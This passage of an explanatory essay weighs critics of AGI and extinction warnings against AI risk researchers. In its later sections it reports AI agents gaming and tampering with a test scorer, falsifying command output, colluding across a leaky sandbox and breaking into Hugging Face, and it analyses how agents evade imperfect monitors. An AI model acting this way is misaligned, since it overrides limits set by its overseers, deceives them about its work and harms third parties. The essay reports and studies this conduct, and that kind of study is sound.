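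| Power concentrated | Hopes or fears about AGI lead to rules that protect the largest companies |
| Energy use and emissions increased | Data centres built in pursuit of AGI add measurably to the use of fossil fuels |
| Users misled by human-like language | People trust a chatbot more, and check it less, when its maker presents it as having a mind |

### The ideologies behind AGI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have tried to explain why people want AGI. They trace the goal to overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope to improve or replace the human body, expect a technological leap that changes everything, or give great weight to the very distant future. Torres explains in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General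 Intelligence?* that they coined the acronym because the same people kept appearing in several of the movements, and listing every connection would have made their paper unreadable.

Gebru says in the same conversation that her main interest was eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Eugenics is historically linked to transhumanism through Julian Huxley, who popularised the word and was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenic ideals, including the ranking of people by intelligence, survive in the new movements.

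This history may explain why AGI attracted some founders, but it is irrelevant to whether AGI is possible or dangerous. It also explains less as the field grows, because many of the companies and engineers now pursuing AGI have no connection to these movements and simply expect it to be profitable.

Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of the history, that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything, because it has no clear specification. Engineers can test a bridge, by contrast, because they know what load it should carry. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks instead. Their objection is sensible, and it applies to today's general-purpose chatbots as well as to AGI. Developers can test a chatbot for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, but they can't list everything users will ask it to do.

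### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The complaint about attention is the most common of the six. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes a Nature editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's existing harms worse.

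In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Each experiment assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they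 would matter.

The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these probabilities upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a 5 per cent threshold would produce about three false positives by chance.

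| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
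| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, and that drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

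This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But participants read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. They also let people rate every risk as high, whereas a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose which risk to address.

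For that reason, the critics' case now rests more on effects on institutions than on individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

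James O'Sullivan (2025), who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, gives some examples in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but its most forceful requirements applied to the largest models and to future systems. Britain created a taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, to study extreme risks. Meanwhile, O'Sullivan writes, algorithms dictate the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and the laws that should protect them are increasingly inadequate.

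Arvind Narayanan interprets the same order differently. He used to believe the distraction argument but has publicly said that he was wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that since the 2023 order, campaigners on catastrophic risk and campaigners on present harms have often benefited from each other's work, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

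The claim about institutions is plausible but unproven, because neither reading shows what would have happened without the warnings. Warehouse workers had little protection from algorithms before 2023 either, so O'Sullivan would need evidence that a government dropped or weakened a measure it would otherwise have passed. Records of staff, budgets and parliamentary time could provide that evidence if somebody collected them.

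### Doom as advertising

Gebru thinks a company is advertising when it warns that its own product could kill everyone, although most people assume that such a warning goes against the company's interests. A buyer who worries that the machine will take over the world has already accepted that it works. Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that Gebru said company heads were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and superintelligent.

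The historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the term to Coxon and to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Seymour doesn't doubt that both men are sincere, but he argues that the danger serves as a reason to build the technology. By this reasoning, if AI could destroy humanity, careful people should build it before careless people do, and they will need a lot of money to do so.

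Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, gives a simpler explanation in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026): the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails".

There is little evidence that the warnings of extinction work as a sales pitch. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he mentions are empowerment and efficiency. Companies therefore don't seem to use extinction to sell to ordinary customers, but they may be aiming the warnings at investors. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and in November the company's shares went on sale in the largest public offering ever. The warnings did not put investors off, but that doesn't show that they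 helped.

Warnings about extinction have not won over the public either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested different ways of talking about AI's dangers and reported that campaigns built on extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. Concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. A company that wanted to keep people from organising against it might therefore prefer them to talk about extinction, as O'Sullivan roughly suspects, though a message that leaves most people unmoved is also poor advertising.

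If the warnings are marketing, it is also unclear why a company would invite regulation. Amodei wrote on 12 September that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, which would cost AI companies money.

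Gebru answers that the companies want regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. At the end of September, their leaders stood beside President Trump and signed voluntary safety standards. She says they want to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. Comparing what companies say about danger with what their lobbyists do when a binding bill comes up would test this claim. A company that publicly called for a slowdown but worked against every enforceable version of it would prove her right.

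Some of the people who give these warnings have nothing to sell. Coxon gave up his job to give his warning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, quote him calling a 10 per cent chance of extinction "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody really knows how to estimate it. They conclude that the company heads may be trying to fool the public, but that AI may still be deadly.

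That conclusion is correct, because a motive is a reason to check a claim but not to reject it. A roofer who says that a roof leaks wants to be paid to fix it, but you can find out whether it leaks by looking at the roof. The same applies to the critics, some of whom sell books and newsletters about AI hype.

### Who gets the blame, and who gets the power

In discussing accountability for the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Hattiangadi and colleagues object to reports that the agents had "gone rogue", because OpenAI had trained the models to be highly persistent, removed many of their safeguards, and left them running for weeks with inadequate supervision. The models then faced tasks that seemed impossible and looked for another way to succeed. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Hattiangadi and colleagues note that even a Roomba vacuum cleaner can do it.

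They are right that OpenAI was responsible. They also say that the facts "lend no credence" to fears about more capable models, but that doesn't follow. A dog's owner is responsible if it bites someone, but people still want to know whether the dog is dangerous. If software predictably ignores its makers' intentions when a task is hard, that is worth worrying about however one describes it.

It is also unclear how much the wording matters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that organisations may overstate how independent their systems are and so obscure the decisions of the people who built them, and that users may grant a chatbot unearned authority or emotional significance. But it adds that researchers still need to establish how much human-like descriptions contribute to exaggerated fears and to the neglect of present harms. An experiment could test whether the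 wording changes how much people blame the company. Half the participants would read that "the AI decided to break in" and half that "the company's software broke in", and both groups would say how much the company should pay.

On power, O'Sullivan argues that predictions of superintelligence let company heads pose as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and few people in charge. As a more specific example, Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The ban would have greatly benefited the industry, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, so the promises had little influence there.

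Power could become concentrated even without AGI rhetoric. Training the best models costs so much that only a few companies can afford it. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. Talk of AGI may help companies raise that money, but the cost itself keeps smaller competitors out.

### Money and the bubble

Hanna and Bender complain that promises of AGI have drawn in billions in private capital and, more worryingly, public money. One of their examples is Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on US data centres over four years, which Altman and others announced at the White House in January 2025. Most of the money is private, though, and the investors would probably not have spent it on schools or clinics otherwise. The complaint is stronger where governments offer tax breaks or build power lines for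 data centres. Marcus refers to "the trillions being invested" across the industry.

Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. He reasoned that every company was training similar models on similar data, so none could keep a lead and they would have to compete on price. Three years later, prices are lower and competition is fiercer. He says the leading AI companies have still not shown they can make a profit, apart from one subsidised quarter at Anthropic. He admits he got the timing wrong, since inflated valuations lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". On 13 November 2026 he wrote that the latest share prices looked to him like a bubble popping.

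They fell much further a week later, on 20 November, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 3.7 per cent and the chipmaker Nvidia lost 13.8 per cent, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell about 9 per cent on their first full day of trading. Bomey calculated in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026) that Nvidia had lost 47.5 per cent, or more than $2.5 trillion, since its record on 6 October.

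Prices then partly recovered. By 1 December the S&P 500 was 5.3 per cent below its record and Nvidia about 34 per cent below its own, according to *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Korea Times. The story attributes the two-month fall mainly to worries that AI would not earn enough to justify the investment. Prices also fell because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a scandal, and because many voters in the midterm elections backed a halt to new data centres. Nvidia had just reported runaway demand for its chips.

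Even a complete collapse would not show that the technology fails. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that last five years. It needs to earn $20 billion a year after running costs to break even. If rivals with equally good models force prices down until it earns only $15 billion a year, its investors lose a quarter of their money. The models may still work perfectly, and customers get them cheaply. Marcus predicts this outcome in his argument about price wars, which would hold even if every model were excellent.

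The usual precedent is the internet, which people used more every year even as the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. Rising prices are no better as evidence, because they show only that investors expect profits.

A crash could still affect when AGI arrives. Developers have relied on more and more computing power, and they would get less of it if lenders stopped funding them. The companies' predicted dates could then turn out wrong for financial reasons, even if their technical forecasts were right. Marcus also argues that models are too unreliable to be worth what they cost, and he can cite the many firms that report no effect of AI on their profits. That claim is about the technology, but share prices can't show whether it is true.

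### Energy

In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru talks about the environmental harm from AI's data centres, which she says aren't really necessary. Hattiangadi and colleagues go further. They argue that the race to build AGI could hasten catastrophic climate change, and that this is a bigger threat than the machines. They write that AI's energy demand will reach 3 per cent of global consumption by 2030 and that fossil fuels will supply most of the increase.

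The 3 per cent figure is misleading as they state it. It closely matches a 2025 projection by the International Energy Agency, but that projection was for electricity, not all energy. It also covered every data centre, including those that stream films and store photographs. The agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so data centres would account for roughly 0.6 per cent of the total.

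By a rough calculation, generating the extra 530 terawatt-hours a year would release about 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if it all came from gas, or about 530 million if it all came from coal. The world's energy use releases about 38 billion tonnes a year, so this would add between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent. The agency also expected renewables to meet nearly half of the growth, which conflicts with the claim about fossil fuels.

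The projection may be too low, because companies have sharply increased their spending on data centres since the agency made it. But even if the growth were twice as large and all of it came from coal, emissions would rise by less than 3 per cent. Hattiangadi and colleagues say the world must cut emissions by 18 per cent before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. AI makes that harder, and a 1 per cent rise in global emissions is a serious harm. It is still a small part of the climate problem, and some of it comes from people who would use a chatbot even if nobody had ever mentioned AGI.

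The burden of data centres is much heavier in some places. They used about a fifth of Ireland's electricity in 2023. People living near a new one may face higher bills and competition for water whatever its share of world emissions, so they have practical reasons unrelated to superintelligence to vote for a moratorium.

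## How the critics differ from AI risk researchers

Bender and Hanna regard AI risk researchers as the pessimistic side of the industry's hype, though the best-known ones want the industry to slow down or stop. These include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). These five disagree about how likely a catastrophe is but largely agree about how one could happen.

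### How people could lose control

Their argument has four steps.

1. Developers don't write a model's goals. They reward behaviour that scores well on something measurable, such as users' ratings or whether code passes its tests. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI report, points out that these are only proxies for helpful conversation and working code, so a model can score highly by doing something nobody wanted.
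2. A model may know what its makers intended and still not act on it. People know that evolution gave them a sex drive because it leads to children, and they use contraception anyway.
3. Whatever a system has learned to pursue, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so once someone has turned it off.
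4. If the system is far more capable than people, they may be unable to stop or correct it.

Russell compares the mismatch between what people ask for and what they want to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026) applies the story to badly thought-out instructions. But even perfectly worded instructions would not remove the problem, because a model can learn the wrong goal in training.

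None of the four steps requires consciousness or a humanlike grasp of meaning. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns rewards for finishing tasks and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking safety rules. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the agent gains 1 point for a finished task and loses 2 for a detected violation, and that an honest attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 90 per cent. If the monitor catches one cheat in five, the agent averages 0.1 points when honest and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 when it cheats. The monitor would have to catch more than 40 per cent of cheats before the agent scored higher by being honest.

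Raising the penalty also works, but only if the agent doesn't get better at escaping detection. If training taught it to escape detection 99 per cent of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 80 points. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe. Extra training in good behaviour may not help either, since an agent that can recognise such training may learn to obey the rules only during it.

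The risk researchers disagree most about what can be done. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Russell thinks engineers could build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Bengio is trying to build an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

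### Which objections meet the argument

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI into four "survival stories":

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- people ban the research
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity
- people can reliably detect and disable any system that would.

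An objection addresses the argument only if it makes at least one of the four more likely. Chomsky's point that language models can't explain how children learn grammar doesn't do this. Neither does Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, without their prediction that the models will fail at tasks. The observation that AI feels nothing doesn't do it either, and Harari accepts that observation while still expecting people to lose control.

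Arguments about scientific barriers answer the risk researchers' concern if they are sound, but the attempted proofs of impossibility are not. If LeCun's case against language models is right, AGI will take longer to arrive, but he is working on a replacement for them himself. The unreliability Marcus points to could lower or raise the risk, because a system that makes frequent mistakes is less likely to complete a long, harmful plan but also less likely to follow its safety instructions every time.

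LeCun has also long argued that evolution gave people a drive to dominate each other, and that machines would have no such drive. This is a stronger reply to films about robot uprisings than to the risk researchers, who think an AI might seize resources simply because they are useful.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), an essay Archer wrote with Nobel Suhendra, disputes the second step. Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, thinks it is contradictory to imagine a machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to see that its orders have become absurd. He argues that a truly general intelligence would question those orders. Language models, he writes, are only "plot extenders", which continue a story but can't assess whether it still makes sense. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar objection to Russell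 in 2019.

Archer is probably right that a machine with such a blind spot would be less than fully general. But a machine could see that an order is absurd without caring that it is. Baum notes that language models can show a good understanding of safety rules when asked about them and then break those rules during a task. Archer's ideal, a machine that reflects on its instructions and adopts its own plans, is not obviously safe either, because it might reject sensible orders as well as harmful ones.

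Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the last step of the argument, since they think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. In AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team rejects this and five of the pair's other theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the unstated assumptions behind arguments about extinction. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how institutions build AI into their work. This is a useful correction, though it helps less if a system can gain access to things that nobody connected it to.

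Nobody has to be certain of any one of the four stories. Someone who gives each story a 50 per cent chance of saving humanity if the others have failed should put the chance of disaster at 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. Moderates on the two sides disagree mostly about those four probabilities.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI had meant each agent to do its cybersecurity exercise alone in a sandbox, closed off from the internet and from other agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and helped each other cheat, and many later joined the break-in.

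According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behavior of AI agents. OpenAI did not pay them. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July an agent that had found no legitimate way to do its exercise set up a message board. More than fifty other agents posted there within hours, and they soon had a cheat that worked on every exercise. They then spent days trying to disguise it because they had wrongly inferred that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated. In over 7 per cent of the transcripts,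 agents had falsified the output of a command, although the examples the investigators saw were crude tests that anyone could spot.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the reason they gave most often was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer, which fits neither side's usual account. This counts against the simple idea that any capable AI will try to keep itself running. It also doesn't look like software maximising its own score, because these agents gave up their scores by ending their runs. Training had apparently produced something closer to loyalty to the group, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for.

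The investigators looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using such message boards in training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own computers after 13 July, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded both matters. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, which LeCun's explanation depends on.

### Leaky sandboxes, misleading words or bad rewards?

LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the incident and others like it (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He called them "totally preventable" and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do.

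LeCun is right about the sandboxes, and a better one might have prevented the incident. But OpenAI had asked the agents to solve exercises, not to break into another company, and the leak doesn't explain why hundreds of them used it to get out. His remedy also requires engineers to keep building sandboxes that can contain AI systems as those systems get better at finding leaks.

Other critics blame the language people used to describe AI. Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in an article on the VUB website that talking about AI as if it were human shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny and even wins the company admiration. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, warns that words such as "wanting" carry unstated assumptions about sentience. She thinks the real danger is inadequate safeguards and the treatment of commercial companies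 as neutral laboratories. She writes that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier and that its own inquiry pointed to reward hacking and extreme persistence.

Mitchell has studied AI and human cognition for four decades (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). She has made the general point for years, and in a 2021 paper she warned against "wishful mnemonics", names such as "understanding" or "goal" that lead researchers to credit a program with more than it has.

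One way to test this criticism is to describe the break-in without such words. A company trained software until it would try almost any way of getting a high score. Hundreds of copies then exchanged information, attacked another company's servers and altered records of what they had done. The company's responsibility is clearer in this description, but the break-in is no less worrying.

Several people who agree on little else blame the rewards used in training, including Hattiangadi and colleagues and the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) argues that training relentlessly optimizes agents for imperfect measures, and that the agents joined the attack because their peers were doing it. He compares the leading models to cars with impressive engines and faulty brakes. He wants simpler measures that are harder to game, and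 models confined to defined fields such as legal work. Rogero, at the institute most associated with predictions of extinction, gives nearly the same explanation.

The critics and AI risk researchers disagree about what happens as models improve. Hattiangadi and colleagues think the break-in doesn't support fears about more capable systems. Rogero reports that more capable models game their rewards in more sophisticated ways. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, written before the break-in, says that models quite commonly cheat on very difficult tasks without making this clear in their results. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that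 METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

So the break-in was not a fluke, and the first two steps of the risk researchers' argument describe it well. It is much weaker evidence for the last two steps, because the agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on a test, and nothing in the findings suggests that they planned to gain lasting power. Developers may also learn to train agents not to cheat like this, although Baum gives a reason to doubt that success in training would carry over to real tasks.

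### Positions compared

| | Is AGI near? | Could AI cause a catastrophe? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomsky | Not through language models | His 2023 essay fears damage to science and ethics, not extinction | The essay proposes no policy |
| Bender | Rejects the question | Not through superintelligence; companies do serious harm now | Resist the hype and hold companies to account |
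| Marcus | Not through language models alone | Extinction very unlikely, other serious harm likely | Regulate AI and fund other methods |
| LeCun | Not through language models; possible by another method | No | Develop world models and engineer systems properly |
| Narayanan | Finds the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent; expects decades of gradual change | Treats loss of control as speculative | Build resilience and keep people in control |
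| Harari | AI will probably surpass people within ten years | Yes | Stop the race to superintelligence; deny AI legal personhood |
| Risk researchers | Mostly yes, within years or a couple of decades | Yes; estimates run from about 10 per cent to near certainty | Slow down or ban superintelligence until someone can show it is safe |

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in the 1950s to market a grant proposal for a summer project, and people now apply it to protein prediction, chess programs, automatic transcription and chatbots. If "AI" names no single thing, it makes little sense to ask how close it is to being general.

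### Open letters and alliances

Both critics and AI risk researchers disagreed among themselves about a proposed pause in AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Harari signed it, as did Marcus, who does not expect AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky refused because he thought the proposed pause was inadequate. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper objected that the letter added to the hype, while Narayanan and Kapoor objected that it focused on speculative dangers.

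Two months later, Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which helps to explain why critics suspected it was marketing. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the rival camps, calls the people who fear extinction "the Doomsayers" but adds that they mean what they say. In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Harari signed a statement that went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

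Marcus also testified to the US Senate in May 2023, beside Sam Altman, in favour of a new agency to oversee AI. Sceptics have good reason to want such an agency, because unreliable systems in important jobs need supervision whether or not they ever become superintelligent.

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of alarm a year since the first letter and thinks the metaphors on both sides derail lawmaking. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever won it would win. Risk researchers have as much reason as Sinha to dislike that speech, because they think a race is the most likely way for people to lose control of AI.

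### Who has forecast better?

In the 2022 tournament, proven forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025, and the AI experts who took part gave it about 9 per cent. AI did reach gold by then, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have given that outcome 22 times the probability that the proven forecasters did. Theirs was a bad miss, but people quote it because it was one of the worst.

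The same forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the experts put it at 3 per cent. The mathematics medal is a reason to trust the lower figure less, because the risk depends partly on how capable AI becomes. But the risk also depends on whether people keep control of AI, which a mathematics contest can't test.

The best evidence against the critics is still Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, whose technical predictions held up much better than its social ones. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, but it ends in 2026, before the intelligence explosion he now predicts.

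Predictions of imminent general intelligence have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2020 Elon Musk expected AI to overtake people in under five years. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

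Sceptics' failed predictions include LeCun's claim that language models could not learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, and Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. Their successes include Brooks's forecasts about robots. Optimists have lately been more accurate about what models can do in mathematics and software, while sceptics have been more accurate about robotics, hospitals and self-driving cars. Neither record covers an AI that does its own research, because nobody has observed one.

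### Speed, scale and direction

Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving fast and that machines could in principle do whatever people do, but doubts that superintelligence will soon transform the world. One of his reasons is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a forecast of the largest and fastest change in history needs very good evidence.

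That is a fair starting point, but evidence can change it a lot. Suppose someone gives the forecast a 1 per cent chance and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. The chance rises to about 9 per cent. Reasonable people can disagree about both the starting chance and the strength of the evidence, and it isn't easy to defend a precise number for either.

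Williams claims that the best sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction of change. This is true of Marcus's and Brooks's arguments and the bottleneck argument, which are all compatible with AI becoming steadily more capable. The impossibility proofs do dispute the direction, but they fail. Bender's complaint is the most serious exception, because progress can't have one direction if "AI" is a collection of unrelated tools. That description fitted the field well twenty years ago, but it fits less well now that one model can write software, prove theorems and translate.

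"Direction" can also mean either that AI is becoming more capable or that people are losing control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI is becoming more capable but deny that people are losing control. Williams's argument supports the claim about capability much better than the claim about control. Incidents such as the break-in are better evidence about control than the Riemann hypothesis is.

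How soon superintelligence arrives also matters a great deal for policy. If it is thirty years away, a pause today would delay useful medicines, and researchers would understand the danger better by the time it became real. If it is three years away, a government that waits for proof will act too late. Williams concludes that sceptics must accept that the other side may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He is right unless the chance is negligible, and no critic has shown that it is.

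Even so, a chance of disaster doesn't justify every precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor object that limiting advanced AI to a few organisations would concentrate power, and that harm would be real even if superintelligence never came. Other measures are worth having on either view. METR wants companies to log incidents like the break-in and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, which would help both regulators who fear extinction and those who only want to know which company to fine.

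Governments could also agree now on what would trigger stricter limits, such as AI doing most of a company's research without supervision. A sceptic who expects that to take decades would give up little by agreeing.
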